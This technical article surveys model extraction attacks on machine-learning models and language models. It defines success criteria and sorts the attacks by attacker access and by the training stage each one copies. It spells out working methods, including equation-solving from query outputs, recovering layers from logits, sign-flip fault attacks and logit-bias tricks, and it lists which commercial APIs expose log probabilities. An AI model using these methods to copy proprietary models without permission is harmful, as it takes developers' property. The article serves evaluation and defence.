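# Model extraction attacks: classifying them by training stage and attacker access, and judging whether they succeeded

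## What model extraction is and what can count as success

A model extraction attack copies some or all of a machine-learning model that its owner meant to keep private. Usually, the attacker sends inputs to a service that runs the model and uses the outputs to build a model of their own, without breaking into the owner's computers. Researchers call the model under attack the victim and the attacker's copy the surrogate. Many also call the attack "model stealing."

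Whether an attack succeeded depends on the standard used to judge the surrogate. The surrogate might have the same parameters as the victim, give the same answers, or only do the same task about as well. It can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so readers can't tell how far an attack succeeded just from the statement that someone extracted a model.

### How developers build and serve a language model

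A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Someone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) can run the model without the owner's involvement.

Training sets a language model's weights in stages. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) in a broad corpus of text. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning is further supervised training that adapts the pretrained model to a task or domain, for instance using sample requests with good answers. Alignment then trains the model on preferences or rewards to shape how it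 behaves, including what it refuses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard order as instruction tuning, then training a reward model (a second model that learns to score answers), then optimising the language model against those scores. Some newer methods learn directly from the preferences.

The training stages differ greatly in cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in building a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of pretraining, including two shorter phases on selected data and long documents, and about nine days for everything after that. Ettinger and colleagues put the total at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per GPU-hour. An attacker who reproduces a chatbot's manner of answering may therefore have copied only something added in the nine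 days after pretraining. The stages also overlap, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of pretraining to prepare the model for what followed.

A developer can publish a trained model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which accepts inputs and returns outputs. Extraction through queries threatens the second arrangement.

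What comes back through the interface needs some explanation, since a language model does not produce text in one step. Given the text so far, its last layer computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, cite a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for GPT-4. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_l$ into probabilities:

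$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{z_j}}$$

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are roughly 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to an added constant. The system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

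A plain text reply therefore omits nearly everything the model computed. Some interfaces return more of it. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a since-archived developer recipe, shows how to request the logarithm of each output token's probability, along with those of up to five likely alternatives. In one example, a model classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. It answered "Art" with a probability of about 97 percent and gave "Sports" a little over 1 percent. The text alone would not have shown that "Sports" was the runner-up. Availability varies between models, even at one company. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports getting log probabilities from GPT-5.1 and an error message from most others in the GPT-5 series.

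### The extraction loop

Attacks on commercial prediction interfaces go back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who copied models that they had themselves trained on the services of Amazon and BigML. Their simplest attack needs no training at all. A logistic regression, a basic classifier for yes-or-no questions, takes an input $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$. Rearranging gives

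$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

which is a linear equation with $d+1$ unknowns, the weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$. An attacker who sends $d+1$ random inputs and reads off the probabilities can, with high probability, solve for all of them. One such attack on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the victim on every input that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

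Nobody has a comparable shortcut for extracting an entire large language model. Carlini and colleagues used algebra to recover one layer from each of several OpenAI models, but most attackers train a surrogate to imitate the victim's replies. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into generating queries, collecting responses and training the surrogate. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds evaluation as a fourth stage.

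The attacker first chooses the queries $q_1, \dots, q_B$, where $B$ is the query budget, the number of requests they may send. They can take questions from public datasets, or start with a few seeds and expand them through templates and follow-up questions. They then submit each query and record the reply $r_i$. The pairs form a training set, and the surrogate $f_S$ is whatever training on that set yields:

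$$\mathcal{D} = \{(q_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}, \qquad f_S = \mathrm{Train}(\mathcal{D})$$

In the simplest attacks, the attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the total difference between its answers and the victim's recorded answers. In more complex attacks, the surrogate generates its own answers, and the attacker trains it to prefer the victim's.

The formula doesn't show that the surrogate usually has some ability before the attack begins. In their comparison of attacks, Liu and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the victim and another Llama model with 8 billion as the initial surrogate. The smaller model could already follow instructions and answer questions before it received any replies from the victim. Its score at that point, the starting score, is not a result of the attack.

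Training one model on another's outputs is also an ordinary engineering technique called distillation, which developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Distillation counts as extraction when someone does it without the owner's permission. The training procedure can be the same either way, so a technical test of the surrogate cannot show whether the owner gave permission.

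Zhao and colleagues use the term more broadly, also counting the recovery of training data and the theft of prompts as extraction. Both can do harm, but neither produces a working copy of the model, so the success criteria for copies don't apply to them.

### Theft and reconnaissance

An attacker's motive determines which kind of copy is useful to them. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two motives in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

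The first is theft. The owner paid for data, computing time and a good deal of trial and error, and the attacker wants the resulting model without the expense. Tramèr and colleagues had already described the commercial version, in which a customer extracts a model to avoid paying for each query. A thief wants a surrogate that does the task well, whether or not its answers match the victim's, so one that outperforms the victim is even better.

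The second motive is reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare a different attack on the victim. Suppose a company filters spam with a private model. An attacker with a close copy can inspect its weights, test thousands of messages in private, and send only those that get past the copy. The same approach works for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a mistake, and for membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. A copy that is *better* than the victim may be less useful here, because the attacker needs to find the victim's mistakes and can't find them using a copy that doesn't make them.

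### Four goals, from strictest to loosest

Jagielski and colleagues turn these differences into four definitions for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Below, $f_V$ is the victim, $f_S$ is the surrogate, and $\theta_V$ and $\theta_S$ are their weights. The expression $\arg\max f(x)$ is the class to which model $f$ gives the highest probability on input $x$.

*Exact extraction* requires the same architecture and the same value for every weight:

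$$\theta_S = \theta_V$$

An attacker cannot recover the exact weights of many common networks from outputs alone, because different sets of weights can produce identical behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues call exact recovery a strawman definition and include it mainly to mark the strictest end of the scale.

*Functional equivalence* drops the demand on the weights and keeps the demand on behaviour. Surrogate and victim must give the same output on every possible input:

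$$f_S(x) = f_V(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole input space, including inputs no user would send. For an image classifier, it includes random static as well as photographs. This is the strictest goal an attacker can hope to reach from inputs and outputs.

*Fidelity* replaces "every possible input" with a stated set or distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{D}_F$, and asks how often the two models agree on it:

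$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\arg\max f_S(x) = \arg\max f_V(x)\right]$$

This version compares only the top class. The result may change with another measure of similarity, such as the distance between the two models' probabilities, or with different inputs. A surrogate can agree with its victim much more on ordinary data, which a thief would probably care about, than on slightly altered data, which someone preparing adversarial examples would care about.

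*Task accuracy* leaves the victim out of the formula. It uses examples with known correct answers $y$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_A$, and asks how often the surrogate gets them right:

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\left[\arg\max f_S(x) = y\right]$$

The first three goals run from strictest to loosest, since an exact copy is functionally equivalent, and a functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on any inputs. Task accuracy fits this order less neatly, because a perfect copy of an imperfect model also copies its mistakes. If a victim answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a surrogate that repeats all of its answers has 100 percent fidelity and 90 percent accuracy, while one that answers every question correctly has 90 percent fidelity and 100 percent accuracy. A surrogate that misses only ten questions, all of which the victim got right, has the same accuracy as the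 victim but agrees with it on only 80. Equal benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of copying.

A surrogate's accuracy also has to be compared with the victim's accuracy and with what the attacker could achieve without the victim. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose developer had trained it on a billion Instagram images. They queried it with public images and defined success as getting a better surrogate from the victim's labels than from the public dataset's own labels. The attack succeeded by that standard, with 64.5 percent accuracy against 62.5 percent for the same training method without the victim. The victim itself scored 84.2 percent.

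These definitions are harder to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot usually picks its tokens partly at random. The victim may word its reply differently when asked the same question twice, so requiring identical text is too strict a test of equivalence. It makes more sense to compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token. An attacker or evaluator who sees only text has to choose a measure of similarity between replies, and any fidelity figure they report depends on that choice.

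Authors do not agree on the names, either, so it is safer to go by the formula than by the label. Tramèr and colleagues report "extraction accuracy", which they define as agreement with the victim, later called fidelity. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" for near-identical output on all valid inputs, which comes close to functional equivalence. Liu and colleagues measure "capability" on held-out tasks and report it separately from fidelity.

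If someone claims a 90 percent successful extraction of a company's chatbot, readers need to know three things to interpret the number. The first is what the attacker could see, which can range from text replies to the weights themselves. The second is which training stage (pretraining, fine-tuning or alignment) produced what the attacker took. The third is what the 90 percent measures, on which inputs, and compared with what starting score.

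## First step: record what the attacker could see

Assessing an extraction claim starts with what the victim returned for each query, because that limits which goals the attacker could have reached. The table below orders the levels of access roughly by how much of the model's computation they expose. Physical measurements don't fit neatly into this order because the attacker takes them from the hardware, regardless of what the interface returns.

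| What the attacker sees | What it reveals | Goals in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (for a classifier, the label only) | The model's final choice | Task accuracy and fidelity, by training a surrogate; functional equivalence for linear models |
| Text with the top few token probabilities | The runners-up and how close they came | The same goals, with more information per query |
| Full logits | A score for every token or class | Functional equivalence for some small networks; the output layer of a large language model |
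| Gradients | How the output or the error responds to small changes | Functional equivalence for networks with one hidden layer, in theory |
| Complete weights | The whole model as released | Nothing more to copy in that model; its earlier versions and training data remain |
| Physical measurements and induced faults | Traces of intermediate values inside the device | Functional equivalence; exact weights of a retrained last layer, in simulation |

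### From text to gradients

Liu and colleagues give their attacker only text. The attacker may know the victim's application domain or model family but gets no token probabilities, hidden states or gradients. Attacks on simpler models can work with even less. Jagielski and colleagues list two earlier attacks that made functionally equivalent copies of linear models from labels alone.

An attacker who sees only text can also estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears, if the service samples its replies in proportion to the model's probabilities. An estimate of a probability $p$ from $n$ replies has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Measuring a 1 percent probability with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 replies. An interface that returns token probabilities can provide the same number in one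 reply.

Returning only the top few probabilities may protect the owner very little. Jagielski and colleagues attacked the classifier trained on Instagram images by having it label a tenth of a public image collection, then training a surrogate on the results. The correct class was among the surrogate's five best guesses 84.8 percent of the time when the classifier returned probabilities for all 1,000 classes, and 85.0 percent when it returned only the five highest. A surrogate trained on the same images with the collection's own labels scored 83.5 percent.

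A few log probabilities also carry a lot of information about a language model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models a one-letter prompt and requested a single token. The log probabilities of that token and its main alternatives were enough to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. They also found that the values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because a service processes each request in a batch with others. If an attacker uses these values in equations, the fluctuations introduce error into the solution.

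An attacker who sees full logits can build a functionally equivalent copy of some small networks. Jagielski and colleagues attacked networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. As the attacker moves along a straight line through the input space, the logits change at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, and then at a new rate. The difference between the two rates gives that unit's incoming weights, except for their sign. The attacker repeats this for every unit, works out the signs, and solves for the second layer by least squares. The method assumes that the victim returns its logits as 64-bit numbers, so the result does not cover interfaces that round them.

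Even unrounded logits do not always make extraction practical. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks with $3k$ hidden units require on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take. For 8-bit pixels and $k = 10$, that is more than $10^{24}$ queries.

The settings an attacker can change also matter. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that Carlini and colleagues' attack can recover an output layer from the top few log probabilities, instead of full logits, if the interface also offers a logit bias. This setting raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens.

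A gradient measures how quickly one quantity changes as another changes slightly. Jagielski and colleagues describe a 2019 attack by Milli and colleagues that recovers a network with one hidden layer from the gradients of its output with respect to its input. Nobody had implemented that attack. Wang and colleagues use the gradients of a model's error with respect to its weights, and computing these normally requires the weights. An evaluator who reads that an attacker "had gradients" should find out which kind.

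Some services return outputs that don't appear in the table. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs studied services that explain a decision by showing a similar case with a different outcome, such as a slightly altered loan application that the model would approve. Each query gives the attacker two labelled examples on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the victim model returns embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an input. A surrogate trained to reproduce them could classify networks of linked items that were not in its training data.

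### What is left for someone who holds the weights

An attacker with a model's complete weights already has an exact copy, so a claim to have "extracted" that model means little. The attacker may still want something the owner held back. For example, a company might publish several fine-tuned versions of a model but keep the pretrained version private. Spectral DeTuning uses such fine-tuned versions to recover the pretrained weights.

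The training data may also remain secret. Wang and colleagues tested how well someone with the weights can tell whether a passage was in a model's pretraining data. They computed the size of the gradients at each layer for 10,000 passages known to be in the data and 10,000 known not to be, then trained a classifier to separate the two groups. On a one-billion-parameter model, the classifier identified 22 percent of the pretraining passages while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the others. Random guessing with the same rate of false alarms would have identified 0.5 percent.

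Wang and colleagues also recovered more than half of a fine-tuning dataset without needing the fine-tuned model's weights. They gave the model the beginning of a record, generated 20 continuations, and ranked them by how much more likely each was under the fine-tuned model than under its public base model. An evaluator should report these results as membership inference and data extraction, not as copies of a model.

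### Measuring or disturbing the device

Some companies sell devices with the model inside, which lets a buyer take measurements that a remote customer cannot. A chip running a network draws power and emits electromagnetic radiation, and both vary with the values it is processing. A 2019 attack by Batina and colleagues used such side-channel measurements to reconstruct entire networks running on a microcontroller. The attack recovered the weights with an error of about 0.0025, according to *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020). *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists timing as another side channel open to an attacker.

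A fault attack disturbs the computation and compares the result with a normal run. Breier and colleagues consider a developer who takes a public image network, keeps all its layers except the last, and trains a new last layer on private data. The attacker buys the device legally and knows the public layers, so they can calculate the value $I$ that enters any connection in the last layer. They run the device once normally and read the probability $z$ of one class. Then they flip the sign of the connection's weight $w$ and read the new probability $\tilde{z}$. The flip changes that class's logit by $2Iw$ and leaves the other logits alone, which gives

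$$w = \frac{1}{2I}\ln\left(\frac{\tilde{z}^{-1}-1}{z^{-1}-1}\right)$$

Recovering a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ classes takes $mn$ faults and $2mn$ runs, plus a few more for its constants. If the public network is ResNet-50, which passes 2,048 values to a new ten-class layer, the attacker needs 20,480 faults to recover the weights.

The recovered values were within $10^{-13}$ of the originals, about the limit of the software's numerical precision, so the attack meets the standard of exact extraction. However, Breier and colleagues simulated the sign flips in software. On real hardware, they showed only that electromagnetic measurements reveal when each multiplication happens, which would let an attacker time the faults. The secret part was also a single layer, and the attack recovers the whole network only because the other layers were already public.

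### Why the usual labels are not enough

Researchers often summarize all this with three labels. With black-box access, the attacker sends inputs and sees only outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some internal numbers, such as logits or token probabilities. With white-box access, they have the weights. The boundaries between these labels vary from paper to paper.

Wang and colleagues let their black-box attacker generate text and also compute the model's loss on any text, which they regard as the access that standard APIs offer. The loss on a passage of $T$ tokens is

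$$\ell(\theta, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. To compute this directly, the attacker needs the model's probabilities for a passage that they chose themselves. The black-box attacker of Liu and colleagues never sees a token probability. Wang and colleagues keep "gray-box" for access to logits.

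Other papers label the same access differently. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, requires a "logprob-enabled black-box interface". *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who sees logits as grey-box, but a comment in its code labels the same query "black-box teacher". The survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) classifies a mathematical attack on GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 as black-box. Wang and colleagues, who build on what appears to be the same attack, call its access grey-box.

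In their systematic survey, Zhao and colleagues instead classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the victim's structure. If an attacker receives only text but knows that the victim is a fine-tuned Llama model, the attack is grey-box by this definition, but Liu and colleagues would call it black-box.

It is safer to record the outputs themselves than to rely on a label such as "black-box". A good record includes the model, the endpoint (the address and service that handled the requests), the dates of the queries, exactly what each reply contained and to what precision, and which settings the attacker could change. For example, "text plus five log probabilities per token, no logit bias" gives a reader far more information than the label does.

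### What commercial interfaces return now

Older attacks often assumed that the attacker could see detailed outputs. *MeaeQ* (2023) already described attacks that use a classifier's full or top-few probabilities as less practical against a public API, and used only labels. Language-model interfaces have since moved toward returning less information too. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which recent models provide log probabilities. The table gives most of those findings and adds GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

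| Model | Date of version | Log probabilities per output token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Up to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | Up to 5, depending on configuration |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | None |
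| All Claude models | – | None |

GPT-6 Astra also rejects custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Customers therefore can't lower it to make replies more predictable, which makes it harder to copy the model and to measure how well a copy matches it.

What an attacker sees can depend on the model's configuration. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting log probabilities from these models with reasoning effort set to "none", but getting an empty list after turning on structured outputs, which force replies into a fixed format. According to the error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support log probabilities.

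What the attacker could see also depends on the endpoint. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that Google's native Gemini interface did not expose log probabilities, while Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, did. *LLMbench* (2026) reports usable log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 and later, which conflicts with Hsiao's finding that Google withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onwards. The two may have used different endpoints, but the sources don't establish whether they did. An interface's documentation is weak evidence that log probabilities were available, since it can describe the option even if some models don't support it.

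Some APIs still return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and got log probabilities from 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach. Those endpoints returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities per token, and they included every available xAI model and several families of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its log probabilities are of little use for copying it. They are more useful to an attacker when a company uses the same software to serve a private fine-tuned version.

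For an attack on the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, it is therefore sensible to assume by default that the attacker saw only text. A claim that the attack relied on token probabilities is credible only if it specifies the model, endpoint and date. The date is worth recording even for a text-only attack because, as *LLMbench* warns, providers can update a model without changing its name.

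### What the attacker knew and owned beforehand

Two attackers who see the same outputs can end up with very different surrogates if one starts with more knowledge or more data of their own. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish domain knowledge, which covers the task and the kind of data it involves, from deployment knowledge, which covers the victim's architecture, training procedure and origins.

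Often the most valuable thing an attacker can know is which public model the victim was built from. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked models that developers had made by fine-tuning BERT, a public language model. The attackers needed no real training data, since even random sequences of words worked as queries when combined with some task-specific rules. By fine-tuning BERT themselves on a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, they got surrogates only slightly worse than the victims. Much of what those surrogates could do came from BERT, which the attackers already had. The attack is therefore good evidence that someone can copy what fine-tuning added, but it doesn't show that they can copy a pretrained model.

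More knowledge does not always produce a better surrogate. *Gecko* (2026) proposes a system that makes a model's encoder (the part that turns an input into features) public and protects the rest. With 6,400 queries, attackers who tuned their surrogate freely reached 85.7 percent accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.5 percent. Accuracy fell to 83.4 percent when they kept the public backbone (the main part of the encoder) fixed, and to 55.8 percent when they kept the entire encoder fixed.

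An attacker who already has suitable data may need thousands fewer queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs that was 97.4 percent accurate. A surrogate trained only on images the victim had labelled reached 79.3 percent accuracy with 250 queries and 94.3 percent with 4,000. When the attacker could also train on the rest of the victim's training images, without their labels, 250 queries were enough to reach 95.8 percent. Anyone who cites that last result to show how little access an attacker needs should mention that the attacker had the victim's training images.

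Even an attacker who knows nearly everything may not get a perfect copy by training. In another experiment, using small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's exact training set and training method. The surrogates agreed with the victim on 93.4 percent of test images, and on 93.7 percent when the attacker also matched the victim's starting weights and the order of its training data. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processors. A surrogate with 93 percent fidelity is therefore about as close as this kind of training can get in that setting.

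## Second step: decide which training stage the attack targets

After establishing what the attacker could see, an evaluator has to identify which training stage produced what the attacker copied. A "stolen chatbot" might mean facts from pretraining, a skill from fine-tuning or refusal behavior from alignment, and evidence that an attacker copied one of these is not evidence that they copied the others.

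A workable test is to identify the artefact the attacker obtained, determine which stage of the victim's training produced it, and choose a measurement that would come out differently if the attacker had failed to obtain it. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a public language model to sort complaints into 20 categories, and an attacker trains a surrogate on its answers. The artefact is the ability to sort complaints the bank's way, which fine-tuning produced. The right measurement compares how often the surrogate agrees with the bank's model before and after the attack, using complaints the attacker never sent.

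An attack targets the training stage that gave the victim the artefact, however the attacker copies it. Attackers usually fine-tune their surrogates whatever they are trying to copy, so "we fine-tuned a model on the victim's replies" doesn't show that the target was a product of fine-tuning. The stage can also depend on the victim, even when the method is the same. *Let Them Steal* (2026) mentions a method for stealing "domain knowledge" from language models with few queries. A general chatbot's medical knowledge probably comes mostly from pretraining, but if a hospital has fine-tuned the victim on its own guidelines, the same method may copy what fine-tuning added.

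### One attack for each stage and type of access

Three of the attacks in the table below have already come up: Carlini and colleagues' recovery of an output layer, Krishna and colleagues' copying of fine-tuned BERT models, and Spectral DeTuning. The other three need a brief introduction.

LoRD, from *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024), trains a surrogate on a victim's replies with a method similar to alignment training. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues that solves for a model's classification layer when the attacker knows the layer's inputs. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that someone with versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning could reconstruct the reward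 function used to train it, up to a constant for each prompt.

| Stage that produced the artefact | Attacker sends queries (black-box or grey-box) | Attacker holds weights (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Carlini and colleagues: recovers the output layer, which pretraining sets and later stages may adjust | Spectral DeTuning: recovers private pretrained weights from several fine-tuned versions |
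| Fine-tuning | Krishna and colleagues: copies the skill that developers added to a public model | Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues: recovers a private last layer; only a partial fit, because the attacker knows the encoder but not the layer |
| Alignment | LoRD: includes two tests of alignment behaviour | Reward reconstruction: recovers the scores that guided training; a proposal, not a demonstrated attack |

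No published survey appears to sort model extraction attacks by the training stage that produced what the attacker takes, so the grid combines attacks that the original papers describe in other terms.

The left column covers quite different kinds of access. LoRD can work from text alone, while Carlini and colleagues need more detailed outputs.

An attack belongs in the right column only if it takes something the attacker did not already have. Someone using Spectral DeTuning wants a different model from the one they have, and someone reconstructing a reward function wants the scores used to train the models they have. Ti and colleagues would leave the column empty because they say model reconstruction applies only to black-box and grey-box access. They are right about the model the attacker already has, but not about these other targets.

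Fine-tuning fits this column worst. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the set of weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ is the set afterwards, the total change is

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Anyone who holds both the base and tuned models can calculate the weight changes from tuning by subtraction, and anyone who holds only the tuned model can already run it. An attacker has something left to extract only if the owner has kept part of the tuned model private. This is the case for Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' attacker and for the device's buyer in Breier and colleagues' fault attack. Both know much of the network but lack full white-box access to the part they want.

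### Where the stages run together

A deployed model has one set of weights, shaped by every training stage that updated them, so one reply can reflect several stages. When a chatbot explains a chemical reaction, the chemistry may come mostly from pretraining, the numbered steps from fine-tuning, and the warning at the end from alignment. The attacker receives all of this as a single piece of text.

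Some artefacts do not come from training. Carlini and colleagues' method also reveals the width of the model's hidden layers, which the developer chose before training began. Ti and colleagues describe attacks that recover decoding settings, the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities, such as considering only the $k$ most likely tokens. Developers can adjust these settings after training without changing the model's weights. An evaluator should record such artefacts as "architecture" or "deployment settings" instead of assigning them to a training stage.

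Instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample requests with good answers, has features of both fine-tuning and alignment. It is supervised training, like the bank's complaint sorting, but it also shapes the model's manner and can teach it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as ways to align a model with human preferences, but elsewhere divides training into only pretraining and fine-tuning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) puts instruction data under alignment.

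A practical rule is to classify by training data, counting sample answers as fine-tuning and preferences or rewards as alignment. Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell the two stages apart. *SoK* cites a classifier that Reuter and Schulze trained to predict whether ChatGPT would refuse a prompt, and attributes the refusals mostly to supervised training and reinforcement learning together. Here "post-training", which covers everything after pretraining, is a more accurate label than either stage alone.

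A refusal may come from a system prompt rather than from training. System prompts are hidden instructions that developers often give a deployed model, which reads them before the user's message. Vassilev and colleagues list them alongside reinforcement learning as ways to restrict what a model produces. If the system prompt forbids legal advice, a surrogate trained on the replies may learn to refuse legal questions, even though the victim's weights contain no such rule. An evaluator who can query the model without the system prompt should check whether it still refuses before attributing the refusals to alignment.

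Ordinary distillation can copy what the victim learned in several training stages at once. Liu and colleagues draw their queries from 12 datasets that include real chatbot conversations, mathematics problems, trivia questions and tests of common sense. The trivia answers depend heavily on facts learned in pretraining, while the conversational replies also reflect how later training taught the victim to respond. A surrogate trained on this mixture doesn't fit in a single row of the grid. It is better to report separate scores for facts, skills and refusals, and to say which stage each is meant to represent.

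The number of queries limits what these scores can show about pretraining. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 queries in most comparisons and never more than 10,000. Even 10,000 replies contain only a tiny fraction of what a large model learns in pretraining. If the surrogate answers trivia questions unrelated to anything the attacker asked, it most likely learned the answers in its own pretraining.

### A measurement for one stage at a time

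The stages are easier to separate if the evaluator has the victim from before and after the stage in question. Let $f_{\text{before}}$ and $f_{\text{after}}$ be those two versions, where $f_{\text{after}}$ is the victim that the attacker queried. The evaluator finds the test inputs on which the stage changed the model's behaviour:

$$C = \{x : f_{\text{after}}(x) \neq f_{\text{before}}(x)\}$$

They then measure how often the surrogate $f_S$ matches the victim on those inputs:

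$$\Pr_{x \sim C}\left[f_S(x) = f_{\text{after}}(x)\right]$$

For chatbots, the evaluator can compare a simpler outcome than the exact text, such as whether the model refused or complied.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, and alignment training changed the victim's decision on 100 of them. A surrogate that behaves exactly like the model before alignment disagrees with the victim on those 100 prompts and agrees on the other 900. Its fidelity is 90 percent, although it has copied nothing that alignment added.

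A high score on the changed prompts isn't enough either. If alignment turned 100 answers into refusals, a surrogate that refuses everything matches the victim on all 100, so the evaluator must also report agreement on the 900 unchanged prompts. The surrogate's score before the attack matters too, because a surrogate that began as a public chatbot may already refuse the same requests as the victim.

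This test is possible when a developer publishes models from successive stages. Outsiders rarely have the earlier versions of a commercial model, so claims about which stage an attacker copied usually rest on indirect evidence. If the victim's base model is public, outsiders can at least use it to separate pretraining from later stages.

### Other ways to sort the same attacks

Existing schemes sort attacks by other properties, and each is useful for a different job.

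In their survey of attacks on language models, Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by the asset taken: functionality, training data or prompts. This suits a company listing what it needs to protect. Functionality covers copying a model's general behaviour, copying a narrow capability, and recovering its parameters or architecture, but the boundaries between these are loose. Zhao and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues' work under both general and narrow copying. They also cite Carlini and colleagues under general copying, but that work recovers an output layer, which cannot generate text without the rest of the model, so it would fit better under parameter recovery. In their broader systematic survey, Zhao and colleagues instead sort by attack mechanism, defence and computing environment.

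Jagielski and colleagues' classification by goal is the most useful one for choosing a test of success. Each goal has a formula, and a claim of functional equivalence needs much stronger evidence than a claim of task accuracy. They list Tramèr and colleagues' attacks under functional equivalence for decision trees, and under task accuracy and fidelity for linear models and neural networks. They developed the scheme for single-task classifiers, so it has no category for which part of a chatbot's training an attacker copied. For example, the goal would be "fidelity" whether a surrogate had 90 percent fidelity on trivia or on refusals.

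Liu and colleagues use the word "stage" for a step of the attack, from acquiring queries to evaluating the surrogate. This helps explain why one attack outperforms another, since their six attacks all interact with the victim in the same way but differ in how they choose queries or train the surrogate. The scheme also shows where an owner can intervene, by inspecting queries as they arrive, altering the replies, or examining a suspicious model afterwards. It does not identify which part of the victim's training the surrogate reproduces.

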